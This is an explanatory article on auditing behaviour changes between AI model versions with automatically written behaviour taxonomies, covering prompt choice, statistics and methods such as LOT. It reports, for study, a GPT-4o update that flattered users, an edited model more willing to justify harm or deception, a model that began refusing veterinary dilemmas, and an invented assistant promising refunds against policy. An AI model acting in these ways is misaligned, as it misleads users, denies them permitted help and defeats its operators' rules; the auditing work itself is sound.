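# Auditing changes between AI model versions with automatically written behaviour taxonomies

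## What the audit compares and what it reports

Companies revise their language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, several times a year, and a revision can change a model's behaviour in unplanned ways. To audit a revision, an auditor gives two versions of the model the same inputs and looks for systematic differences in their answers. One family of audits, which grew out of research from 2022, uses another language model to do most of the reading. That model reads a sample of answers from both versions, lists behaviours on which the versions seem to differ, and then uses the list to label further answers.

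A *version* is a model together with its settings: the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation), the sampling settings (which control how random the answers are), and whether the model reasons at length before it answers. The *prompt set* is the collection of inputs that both versions receive, and an *output* is one answer. A *feature* is a behaviour defined in a phrase or sentence, such as "checks its answer before finishing", and a *taxonomy* is the list of features the auditor uses to label outputs. The *proposer* is the language model that reads outputs and writes candidate features. The *labeller* is the language model that decides whether an output shows a feature; papers also call it an annotator, a judge or a discriminator. The same model can do both jobs.

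### Why fixed benchmarks miss changes

The usual way to check a new version is to run it on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks detect only what their designers built them to detect.

OpenAI ran into this limit in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the benchmark results had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update because of these results, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.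 No test in the release process tracked sycophancy.

Sycophancy was a known worry, so somebody could have written a benchmark for it beforehand. It is harder to imagine anyone writing one for the change described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff found the increase without a falling score to alert them. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" a few times asked them to include it in the check.

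OpenAI later traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses. An audit without the Nerdy system prompt would have found a much smaller change, which is a good reason to count the system prompt as part of the version.

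The format of a benchmark can hide a change too. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts directly in the weights of the model Llama 3 8B. Its scores barely changed on a standard set of personality questions, which compares how probable the model makes "Yes" and "No" as its next word. In full-length answers, though, the edited model often ignored the prompt and wrote about the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR. One of the edited facts concerned Tirana, the Albanian capital.

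### Fixed and open taxonomies

An auditor who reads full answers still needs categories to sort them by, and can either choose these in advance or derive them from the answers. Social scientists who analyse interviews have long faced the same choice when they attach *codes*, which are labels for concepts or categories, to passages of a transcript. Degeling and Rock (2020), in *Qualitative Research for One Health*, distinguish deductive coding, where the researcher starts with a set of codes, from inductive coding, where the researcher develops them gradually from the data. A *fixed* taxonomy in an audit is deductive because people write it before they look at the outputs. An *open* taxonomy is inductive and can grow as the proposer reads more.

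*Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. Several earlier studies of how models reason had used the same four categories: verification, backtracking (giving up an approach that fails), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the desired result. The open taxonomies built with the paper's method, LOT, included behaviours that fit none of the four well. Two text-only models tried to "visualise" molecules by writing out their structural formulas. For 20% of the problems in a mathematics set, a model that had learned to reason on programming tasks wrote a Python function to solve the problem. The comparison model showed code-based reasoning on only 2%, where it read diagram code already in the question.

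Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an open taxonomy can miss changes, because their procedure stops adding features once the taxonomy is enough to tell the two models apart reliably. If the models differ in six ways and three of these are enough to separate them, the other three may never be listed. A behaviour's absence from an open taxonomy is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour has not changed. With a fixed taxonomy, the auditor knows that the audit checked every listed behaviour and can repeat the same checks on the next version.

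An auditor can combine fixed and open categories. Degeling and Rock describe a hybrid called framework analysis, in which the codes come from questions that policymakers want answered, but the researcher may add codes for unexpected themes. This seems a sensible model for audits, with a fixed core of behaviours on which somebody must give a verdict and an open part for surprises. People can also make the final decisions about categories. In *To Classify is to Interpret*, Meier and Glinka (2023) built software for sorting thousands of questions about science that citizens had sent in. A ready-made academic scheme would have overridden the citizens' own perspective. The software only suggests which questions belong together, and a person decides. The audits discussed here automate much more of that judgement.

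### Where the method came from

Automatic inductive coding began with a general problem about text. *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) looked for descriptions that hold more often in one collection of texts than in another, such as "is military-related". GPT-3 was shown five texts from each collection and completed a sentence about how the groups differ. Because five texts are a poor sample, a second model, the verifier, checked about 60 candidate descriptions on 400 random pairs of texts and ranked them. The method was tested on 54 pairs of collections for which people had already written descriptions. A mid-sized GPT-3 without special training or a verifier came close to the human description 7% of the time. With both, it did so 61% of the time, and a larger GPT-3 reached 76%.

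A year later, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added a goal. Somebody who compares patients' reports on two drugs wants to know about side effects, such as "mentions feelings of paranoia", and has no use for differences in spelling. They also gave a simple measure of how far a description *h* separates collection A from collection B:

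V(*h*) = (average certainty that *h* is true of a text in A) − (the same average in B)

When the answers are yes or no, V is the share of texts in A with the feature minus the share in B, which most audits of model versions are meant to estimate. Zhong and colleagues split each collection in half, using one half to find descriptions and the other to check them. Some of their 675 test problems compared the outputs of two language models, which is the basic task of such an audit.

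### The steps in order

Current audits differ in detail but follow much the same sequence.

1. **Prompts.** The auditor chooses the prompt set. Kempf and colleagues drew 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and kept another 500 for testing. Every finding is relative to this choice: a behaviour that no prompt brings out will not appear in the report.
2. **Outputs.** Both versions answer every prompt. The auditor sets some of the answers aside as *held-out outputs*, which the proposer never sees. Pope and colleagues make this split by prompt, so that near-identical answers to one question cannot land on both sides.
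3. **Proposed features.** The proposer reads outputs from both versions and writes down candidate differences. Pope and colleagues typically show it 20 pairs from a group of related prompts and ask for one statement. Kempf and colleagues ask for the differences on every single prompt, group similar ones together and have a model summarise each group.
4. **Labels.** The labeller goes through further outputs and marks each feature as present or absent. Some audits use a comparison instead: the labeller sees two answers to one prompt, without knowing which version wrote which, and picks the one that shows the feature more strongly, or neither.
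5. **Tests.** The auditor compares the versions on the held-out outputs and asks whether chance alone could have produced the difference. With dozens of features some will look different by luck, and the calculation has to allow for that.
6. **Report.** The auditor merges overlapping features and lists the differences that survived, with their sizes.

The auditor can also test the procedure itself by running it on two samples from the same version, where it should find no differences (a *null test*), or on a change made on purpose (a *planted difference*).

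### What a finished report looks like

Kempf and colleagues used their audit to compare a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a later preview. Three of the findings follow, slightly shortened.

| Finding | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The preview uses tables to present organised information | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| The preview structures its responses with clear formatting, headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |
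| The stable release prefers continuous narrative to segmented formats | 15.6% | 84.6% |

Frequency is the share of held-out prompts on which the labeller judged that one of the two answers showed the behaviour more strongly. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which that answer came from the version named in the finding. Readers need both columns to interpret a finding. The labeller judged that the preview used headings more on about 61% of all prompts and the stable release on about 26%, so the tendency is broad but has many exceptions. For tables, the figures were 11% and 0.4%, so differences were rare, but the preview nearly always used tables more when they occurred.

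Kempf and colleagues checked the finding about tables with a simple text search, which found tables in 0.7% of the stable release's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. This supports the finding, though tables are about the easiest feature for a labeller to spot. Three language models rated how interesting each finding was, and they gave those about tables and headings only 1 out of 5.

Reports can also take the form of prose. For their model with the ten edited facts, Pope and colleagues confirmed about 90 statements in an average run over three prompt sets. That is too many to read easily, so a language model condensed such results into a few themes, including the drift into Eastern European politics, a habit of treating ordinary questions as items in a psychological assessment, and a greater willingness to justify harm or deception. Only the statements had passed a statistical test on held-out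 outputs, so the themes, which a busy reader will turn to first, are the least well-checked part of such a report.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Papers in this field use the word "accuracy" for two largely unrelated quantities, which causes a lot of confusion.

*Source accuracy* measures how well the version that wrote an output can be identified from its labels. Suppose an auditor takes 100 held-out outputs, 50 from each version, and gives only their labels, such as "table yes, apology no", to a classifier, a small statistical program. If the classifier identifies the right version for 80 of them, source accuracy is 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. Both LOT and Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues' *VibeCheck* (2024) evaluate a taxonomy partly by a score of this kind. The accuracy column in the Gemini findings is a similar measure, calculated for one feature at a time.

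*Labelling accuracy* is how often the labeller is right about a feature, measured by two rates. Suppose careful human readers find that the model checks its answer before finishing in 40 of 100 outputs. The labeller marks 34 of those 40 as having the feature, so its *true positive rate* is 34/40, or 85%. It also wrongly marks 3 of the other 60, so its *false positive rate* is 3/60, or 5%.

A labeller's accuracy in recognising behaviours can differ from a classifier's accuracy in using those labels to tell the versions apart. A labeller might recognise apologies perfectly, but if both versions apologise equally often, those labels won't help a classifier identify which version wrote a response. Or a labeller might mark "promises a refund" whenever the word "refund" occurs. If the new version merely uses the word more often, the labels will help the classifier even though they are wrong about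 promises.

### A running case

In an invented example, a shop updates the language model it uses as its customer-service assistant. The share of the assistant's outputs that promise a refund the shop's policy does not allow rises from 2% before the update to 4% after it. The auditor does not know these true rates and has to estimate them from labels.

The audit produces a taxonomy of 18 features. This is a realistic size, because Chen and colleagues got 18 features per run on average when they built a taxonomy for the same pair of models five times. One of the shop's features is "promises a refund the policy does not allow". On this feature, the labeller has a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5% for both versions. The shop wants a certificate, roughly a statement that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance.

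## Choosing prompts and collecting outputs

The prompt set limits what an audit can find. Auditors can draw prompts broadly from real use, group them by topic, or write them to test for a known risk.

### Broad, grouped and targeted prompts

Broad prompts suit an auditor who does not know what has changed. The 1,000 WildChat prompts that Kempf and colleagues used cover many topics and target no particular behaviour, but they can still reveal a fairly narrow change. In one test, the researchers compared a small Qwen model with a copy trained on risky financial advice. Their audit found that the copy gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This finding applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out prompts (3.4%), but it was right about which model was which every time.

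In another of their tests, broad prompts failed to reveal a known behaviour. The researchers audited a copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. The training had worked, because the assumption appeared when they asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to bring it out. The researchers collected 200 answers to each of those 57 from both models, and both assumed a female user in under 7% of answers, with no significant difference between them. A further 513 prompts, picked from almost 20,000, gave the same result. More WildChat prompts would probably not have helped, because somebody who already suspected the behaviour would have had to write more questions like the one about the wedding.

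Grouping prompts by topic makes it easier to see changes confined to one topic. The proposer reads one group at a time, so such a change appears in much of its input. The auditor can also check whether a difference found in one group holds in the others. Pope and colleagues used three collections. One contains statements about personality and beliefs, already sorted into 135 categories. For the other two, which contain questions about common misconceptions and prompts designed to elicit stereotypes, software grouped prompts with similar meanings. But the proposer writes only one statement per group, so it may leave out a smaller difference on the same topic. Results also depend on which collection the auditor picks. Some newer audits instead let an agent write its own prompts as it goes.

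Targeted prompts test for failures that could affect the model's users. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, wrote 25 programming prompts in three categories: authentication, data validation and structured output. They ran the prompts by hand on seven Claude models. Functions for authentication and database queries stayed stable from model to model, but output on tasks involving JSON did not. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the required Python, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata. An average over all 25 prompts could have hidden these differences. The researchers acknowledge that they based the prompts on failures they already anticipated, so the set may miss others.

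Targeting makes a large difference for the shop's assistant. Suppose a tenth of customers' messages concern refunds, and the assistant makes improper refund promises only in reply to those. The overall rates of 2% for the old version and 4% for the new one then correspond to 20% and 40% among refund messages. With 60 ordinary messages, the auditor can expect about one improper promise from the old version and two from the new, compared with 12 and 24 with 60 refund messages. The 40% rate applies only to refund messages, so the auditor has to multiply it by their share of all messages to get the overall 4%. It makes sense for the shop to use both sets of messages and report the results separately.

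### How many prompts to use

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of a version's outputs, the chance that a single output lacks it is 1 − *p*. If the proposer reads *n* outputs to different prompts, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Share of outputs with the behaviour | 60 prompts | 300 prompts | 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 95% | over 99.9% |
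| 0.1% | 6% | 26% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 3% | 10% |

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of outputs, it takes about 3/*p* prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That is about 300 prompts for a behaviour in 1% of outputs and 3,000 for one in 0.1%.

Even then, the proposer must detect it. If the proposer detects half of all occurrences, the 45% in the table falls to 26%. A single occurrence may also get lost when Kempf and colleagues group similar differences, because there is nothing to group it with.

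The auditor also wants to know which version shows the behaviour more. With 60 ordinary messages to the shop, there is a 91% chance that the new version makes at least one improper refund promise. But the chance that it makes more than the old version is only about 64%, and about 17% of the time the old version makes more. A tie or reversal does little harm if the proposer still lists the behaviour as a feature, because the auditor then measures the difference on the held-out outputs. It does more harm if the proposer reports only behaviours that look more common in one version.

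### Pairing, splitting and repeating

Both versions should answer the same prompts, because what people ask can change along with the model. Suppose the shop compared last month's conversations with the old version and this month's with the new one. If a faulty product had led more customers to ask for refunds, refund promises could rise even if the two versions behaved identically. The auditor should also store each output with its prompt. As Kempf and colleagues point out, the meaning of advice to go ahead depends on whether the user asked about helping a friend or hurting one.

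If the auditor does not split the outputs by prompt, the held-out test can mislead. Suppose the auditor collects ten answers to a question about a lost parcel and puts five on each side of the split. The proposer notices that the new version recommends a particular courier's claim form, and the same recommendation appears in the held-out answers. This confirms only how the new version answers that question, but the report will read as if the finding applied to customers in general. Near-copies of a prompt should also stay on the same side. Two of the WildChat prompts that Kempf and colleagues print ask for chapters of the same Morocco travel guide in almost the same words, and a simple split by prompt could easily separate them.

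Each prompt needs more than one answer because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Some of this variation is deliberate, since models normally pick each word with some randomness. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that the underlying probabilities also vary with the hardware and with the other requests the provider is processing at the same time.

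Some models answer repeated prompts less consistently than others. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put moral dilemmas to ten models and later repeated some of the prompts exactly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same verdict 98.8% of the time after two weeks, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time after three to 14 days. If an auditor collects only one answer per prompt from each version, they cannot tell whether a changed answer comes from this inconsistency or from the update.

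Repeated answers are a poor substitute for more prompts, though. Suppose 2% of prompts can trigger a behaviour, and each of those does so half the time, so the behaviour occurs in 1% of outputs. One answer to each of 60 prompts gives a 45% chance of seeing it. Five answers to each raise this to 69%, but one answer to each of 300 prompts, which costs about the same, gives 95%. With only 60 prompts, more repeats can't raise the chance above about 70%, because there is a 30% chance that none of the prompts can trigger the behaviour. A reasonable plan is to spend most of the budget on new prompts and collect at least two answers per prompt from each version. The second answer can also be used for a null test.

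### When a model changes under the same name

Companies usually access a model over the internet by sending its name to a provider, and the provider can change the system that runs under that name. Chauvin and colleagues list ordinary reasons for such changes, including faster software, different hardware and fixes for newly discovered misuse. An auditor who collects the old version's outputs in March and the new version's in May may therefore measure the effects of these changes as well as the intended update.

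The most detailed case from 2026 comes from Huang, who put the same questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August through the same software. With reasoning set to "low", the model's written reasoning fell from 279 characters to none. With reasoning off, the influence of the order in which the options appeared roughly halved, from −0.176 to −0.091 on a scale from −1 to 1. This result comes from only 11 groups of matched questions, but the drop was similar in larger comparisons. The effect of asking whether the model opposes an action, instead of whether it approves, stayed at −0.273. The model also began to refuse two dilemmas about veterinary care. Huang could not identify the cause of the changes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the weights behind an existing model name stay fixed, but the systems around them, such as safety classifiers, may change.

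Over a longer period, the old version may disappear. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how models acting as venture capitalists treat founders of different backgrounds, in September 2025 and again in September and October 2026. By the second round, providers had retired two of the four models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still favoured graduates of elite universities, but the advantage was about four fifths of its original size. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, and they missed their deadlines in both cases that Facchini could check. An auditor should therefore collect plenty of outputs from the old version while it is still available, because it may be impossible to run new prompts on it later.

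A product can change even when the model does not. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its programming tool to three changes:

- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed the bug on April 10.
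- On April 16, it added strict word limits to the system prompt. It removed them on April 20, after one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models.

The model names stayed the same, and the changes did not affect customers who used the programming interface (API) directly. Since a version includes its settings, anyone who audited "Opus 4.6" through Claude Code that spring could have been testing several versions.

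Other reports are harder to interpret. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes tests that Kirgis and colleagues ran on ChatGPT-5 two months apart, in which the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. They used a model name that the provider can redirect to newer models, so a dated name is safer where one exists. But in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) reports that under a dated GPT-4o name, a strong effect in all eight runs in May became exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu attributes this to a silent update, but both sets of runs went through a third-party service, and the strong effect was back on June 27 through a different one. A fault somewhere along the route could also explain the zeros.

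In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots repeatedly scored the same political actions. For several models, scores collected 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, compared with 0.67 to 0.88 points between those models and others on the same day. The 25-day differences include ordinary variation between runs, so they overstate how much the models changed. Even so, collecting outputs a few weeks apart could produce a difference almost as large as switching models.

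Chauvin and colleagues describe a cheap way to watch for hidden changes to a model. They send it the single letter "x", ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply, and check whether the probabilities of the possible tokens have shifted. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, they monitored 189 hosted models and found 37 suspected changes affecting 29 of them. Of the 37, 34 were to models with published weights, so publishing the weights does little to prevent hidden changes when somebody else runs the model. The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities, and only 23% of the services they could reach on one large platform did. It can also pick up a harmless change of hardware, so an alarm is a reason to repeat some prompts and look at the answers.

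### What to record

These cases suggest a minimum record for every output:

- The exact model name, the provider, and the date and time of the request.
- Everything the model received, including the system prompt and any descriptions of tools. Huang found that Anthropic's command-line client, in its default setup, surrounded a test question with a system prompt of 17,766 characters and descriptions of 30 tools. Direct requests to the API avoid this.
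- The sampling settings and the maximum length. Kempf and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens, and a cap like this could cut off a feature such as "checks its answer before finishing".
- The reasoning setting and how much reasoning actually took place, since reasoning can affect the behaviours under study. At the "low" setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did no reasoning in 96.5% of Huang's requests.
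- Refusals, errors and empty answers. If the auditor drops them, a new habit of refusing will vanish from the data.

The auditor should send each prompt to both versions at about the same time, so that a change in the provider's systems is less likely to affect only one of them. Huang also recommends collecting part of the data again before combining results from different dates. If the old version's later answers differ from its earlier ones as much as the new version's answers do, the auditor has no good reason to attribute the difference to the update.

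## Building a taxonomy that tells the versions apart

Once the auditor has outputs from both versions, the next step is to list the features. One approach builds the list from a classifier's mistakes. The classifier predicts which version wrote an output, using only the features listed so far. When it is wrong, a language model reads the misclassified outputs and adds a feature that would have helped.

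*VibeCheck* used a loop of this kind in 2024 to compare ordinary answers. In September 2025, Chen and colleagues published LOT ("LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy"), whose loop is simpler because it only adds features. They built it to compare *reasoning traces*, the working that some models write out before they answer, but the same steps apply to answers. The machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 lists the work under a new title, *Discover the distinguishing and effective reasoning patterns among LLMs via an LLM*.

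### How LOT adds features

LOT starts with an empty list and one pair of traces, in which two models work on the same question. The proposer sees each trace labelled with a codename for the model that wrote it, because a real name can reveal a model's size or speciality. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, for example, became "Omelet". For each difference between the traces, the proposer writes a short name, a definition and an example from the traces.

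The list starts empty, but the instructions mention the four categories that earlier studies used as a fixed taxonomy, including verification and backtracking. The proposer can propose others, but when one of these four appears in the finished list, the prompt may be part of the reason.

The labeller then turns each trace into a row of numbers in one of two ways. With *presence encoding*, a feature gets a 1 if it occurs anywhere in the trace and a 0 otherwise, so a model that checks its work once looks the same as one that checks it nine times. With *frequency encoding*, the labeller matches each sentence in the trace to a feature or to none, and records how often each feature occurs.

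Next, LOT trains a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that turns these numbers into a probability. For an old and a new version, the formula is

P(new) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is the label for one feature, and training fits each weight *b* to the labelled outputs. With presence encoding, finding a feature with weight *b* multiplies the odds that the output came from the new version by a factor of e^*b*.

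### One pair through the loop

Suppose the shop runs LOT with presence encoding on its customer-service assistant. In the first pair, a customer asks about a late parcel, and only the new version apologises. The proposer writes the feature "apologises before answering".

The labeller now checks 40 more pairs for this feature, the batch size Chen and colleagues used. It finds an apology in 24 of the new version's 40 outputs and 8 of the old version's. Of the 32 outputs with an apology, 24 came from the new version, so the classifier gives any output with an apology a 75% chance of being new. For an output without one, the chance is 16 in 48, or 33%. The odds that an output is new are therefore 3:1 with an apology and 1:2 without one, a sixfold difference.

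LOT then tries the classifier on another pair from the training set. A customer wants to return a kettle after 45 days, although the shop's policy allows only 30. The old version apologises and declines, while the new version promises a refund without apologising. Since the classifier uses only apologies to tell the versions apart, it attributes both outputs to the wrong version.

After this failure, LOT sends the pair back to the proposer with the correct sources and the current list. The proposer adds "promises a refund the policy does not allow". The labeller checks another 40 pairs for both features, then LOT retrains the classifier and moves on to the next pair.

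Nobody has checked the first 80 labelled outputs for refund promises, so their rows have a gap. With presence encoding, LOT fills these gaps with zeros, as if the feature were absent, which makes new features look weaker than they are. Suppose a feature occurs in 80% of the new version's outputs and 20% of the old version's. Its presence should multiply the odds that an output came from the new version by 16. If half of each version's rows hold filled-in zeros, the apparent rates fall to 40% and 10%, and the factor drops to 6. With frequency encoding, LOT estimates the missing count from the most similar traces that have one, and Chen and colleagues found this more stable.

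They fill gaps with zeros only during training. For their findings about behaviour, they label every feature in a separate set of test traces. An auditor should do the same, because the zeros would distort any estimate of how often a version shows a feature.

LOT stops when 20 consecutive iterations add nothing to the list, or when it has used twice as many samples as the training set holds.

### Lists that are too short or too long

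Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LOT can stop before it has listed every difference, and the shop could easily run into this problem. Suppose the new version opens 95% of its outputs with "Hi there!" and the old version never does. Once the greeting is on the list, the classifier fails only on the 5% of pairs where the new version leaves it out, or about ten pairs in 200. The new version makes an improper refund promise in only 4% of its outputs, so the proposer has about a 34% chance of seeing even one such promise among the ten failed pairs. If it read all 200 pairs, it would almost certainly see one.

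A harmless but obvious change can therefore hide a rare and harmful one. The auditor could cut the greeting from the outputs, tell the proposer to ignore it, and run LOT again. Chen and colleagues did not test this, and the auditor would have to repeat it for every obvious change.

Two nearly identical versions create the opposite problem. A classifier that is only guessing gets both outputs of a pair right about a quarter of the time, so roughly three pairs in four go back to the proposer. The proposer is told that the current list cannot distinguish these outputs, and that it should find what is missing and "think creatively". A language model will usually find something, even if the two outputs differ only by chance, so a long list is no evidence that an update changed much. To judge that, the auditor has to check source accuracy on held-out outputs and then test the individual features.

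### Results for 12 reasoning models

Chen and colleagues applied LOT to 12 open-weight reasoning models and five sets of questions: graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME), and working out what Python code does (CRUXEVAL and part of LiveCodeBench). They collected 24,444 traces, one per question from each model, or 2,037 per model. Because they had only one trace per question from each model, they could not run a null test to measure LOT's source accuracy when there is no difference to find. They used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, for all the proposing and labelling.

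Source accuracy was between 80% and 100% when two models differed strongly in size, base model or speciality. In one series of tests, the researchers compared Qwen3-32B with smaller models from the same family. Accuracy was 80% to 93% against the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and fell as the models got closer in size. The features are plausible descriptions of stronger and weaker reasoning. The large model more often checked whether its approach suited the problem, while the small ones tended to re-examine the same information, for instance by repeatedly stating that the net field inside a conductor is zero.

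Chen and colleagues compared LOT with three other ways to identify the source of a trace:

- In few-shot prompting, Llama saw up to 15 example pairs with their sources and then had to assign new traces directly. On average, LOT was 23.8% more accurate.
- In verbalised machine learning (VML), Llama wrote decision rules in plain language, revised them after each batch of examples, and applied them itself. LOT was 19.6% more accurate.
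- The fixed taxonomy consisted of the four categories named in LOT's instructions, with the same labeller and the same type of classifier. LOT was 11.7% more accurate.

These averages come from the Qwen3 comparisons. On MATH-500, the fixed taxonomy did about as well as LOT for all but the two smallest models.

Long traces are a problem for few-shot prompting and VML. An AIME trace averages 16,000 tokens, so three example pairs and the two traces to be assigned fill Llama's entire context window, the amount of text it can read at once. LOT needs only one pair at a time to propose features, and the logistic regression combines evidence from hundreds of traces.

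Some of the differences LOT found are between models with nearly equal benchmark scores. Qwen3-14B and QwQ-32B both answered about 98% of the LiveCodeBench questions correctly, but Qwen3-14B spent more steps running through the code with example inputs, while QwQ-32B spent more analysing the input parameters. On CRUXEVAL, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and AceReason both scored about 84%, but Phi-4 kept checking that its answer was in the required format. Chen and colleagues suggest that it learned to do this in training, where a correct answer is rewarded only if a program can extract it from the text.

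### A model and its retrained successor

Most of these comparisons involve models that differ far more than two versions of one product would. The closest to a version change is the comparison between AceReason-Nemotron-14B and the model it started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. According to its model page, *AceReason Nemotron 14B* (2025), the developers trained it entirely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This raised its score on the 2024 AIME problems by 8.9 points, to 78.6%.

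Chen and colleagues report these source accuracies for the pair:

| Questions | LOT, presence | LOT, frequency | Fixed taxonomy, presence | Fixed taxonomy, frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 58% | 90% | 58% | 87% |
| AIME | 53% | 80% | 53% | 67% |
| MATH-500 | 62% | 65% | 54% | 54% |
| CRUXEVAL | 83% | 89% | 70% | 88% |
| LiveCodeBench | 86% | 95% | 66% | 89% |

Retraining clearly changed the model's reasoning, but how visible the change is depends on the prompt set. An auditor who used only MATH-500 would get 65% and might conclude that little had changed.

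On the science questions, presence encoding barely beats guessing, while frequency encoding reaches 90% accuracy. The two models apparently use much the same reasoning steps but differ in how often they use them. Chen and colleagues saw this pattern on the harder questions generally. An audit of long traces that records only whether a behaviour occurs could miss most of this kind of change.

The advantage of the open taxonomy is less clear here than in the overall results. With frequency encoding, the fixed list of four categories comes within three points of LOT on both GPQA and CRUXEVAL. Counting behaviours seems to matter more than having the right categories, at least for these questions. Trace length may also explain part of the result. If reinforcement learning made the traces longer, most counts would rise with them, and the classifier could tell the versions apart even if the mix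 of behaviours stayed the same. The baselines did not include a classifier that uses only trace length, which would show how much length matters.

The test sets are also small. LOT trains on 80% of the GPQA questions and 75% of the AIME questions, which leaves about 40 GPQA questions and 15 AIME questions for testing. The gap between 90% and 87% on GPQA is about one question. An accuracy of 80% on 15 questions is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

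### Whether a second run finds the same features

A proposer that works with some randomness may write a different list each time. Chen and colleagues built five taxonomies of about 18 features each for one pair of models, the DeepSeek distillation and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, on CRUXEVAL, and these show how much the lists vary. Software grouped the 93 features from all five runs by meaning into 17 clusters, and the researchers named the theme of each cluster by hand.

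Chen, Mao and colleagues count 11 themes that appeared in at least four of the five runs (*Their thoughts tell who they are*, a web page about the method). Three themes appeared in three runs, two in two runs, and one in a single run. The lists had less in common early in training, and most features had not appeared in four of the five runs until after the sixth update. Source accuracy averaged 97.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.1%.

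The researchers conclude that the runs cover almost the same themes. For an audit, though, it matters more how much a single run leaves out, and by these counts an average run missed about three to five of the 17 themes. All five runs could still identify the source, so high source accuracy is again weak evidence of completeness. The two models are also easy to tell apart. Two versions of one product have fewer obvious differences, and their lists might vary more from run to run. It seems sensible to build the taxonomy several times and pool the features before labelling, especially as labelling features usually costs more than proposing them.

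### Whether the features affect the answers

A feature can help identify a model without affecting the quality of its answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether each feature was linked to correct answers on GPQA by calculating an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer when the feature is present divided by the odds when it is absent. For Qwen3-1.7B, "verifying solutions against given options" had an odds ratio of 2.78. The feature was about three times as common in the traces of Qwen3-32B.

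However, a behaviour typical of the stronger model is not necessarily helpful. Qwen3-32B wrote out molecular structures more often than Qwen3-8B, but the odds ratio of this behaviour for Qwen3-32B was 0.43. Qwen3-32B may write them out mainly on hard problems, or plain text may be a poor way to draw a molecule.

To find out whether the behaviours cause better answers, the researchers wanted to get the smaller models to use the helpful ones more. Just asking them to seemed unlikely to work. When the researchers told models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model", only Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small did so slightly more than half the time, and most of the others almost never did.

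They edited the reasoning instead. Each small Qwen3 model summarised its own trace as a list of steps, added or removed steps according to the odds ratios, expanded the edited list into a full trace, and answered from it. For the models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 3.3% to 5.7%, averaged over ten runs. Traces summarised and expanded without editing did significantly worse, so the rewriting alone does not explain the gain.

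Qwen3-1.7B was the exception, because summarising damaged its reasoning so much that the edited traces did worse than the originals, though still better than the unedited expansions. The model was also the worst at following the instruction about the opening sentence.

The experiment suggests that LOT finds some behaviours that matter. But the models received all the recommendations at once, so it is unclear which features were responsible for the gain. The odds ratios also came from GPQA, the benchmark used to measure the gain, so the same advice may help less elsewhere.

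### VibeCheck and its filters

*VibeCheck* also expands its list using misclassified outputs, but its features are axes such as "formal to friendly". The labeller is a judge that compares two answers to the same prompt on each axis. The score is 1 if model A's answer is further along the axis, −1 if model B's is, and 0 if they are level or the axis does not apply.

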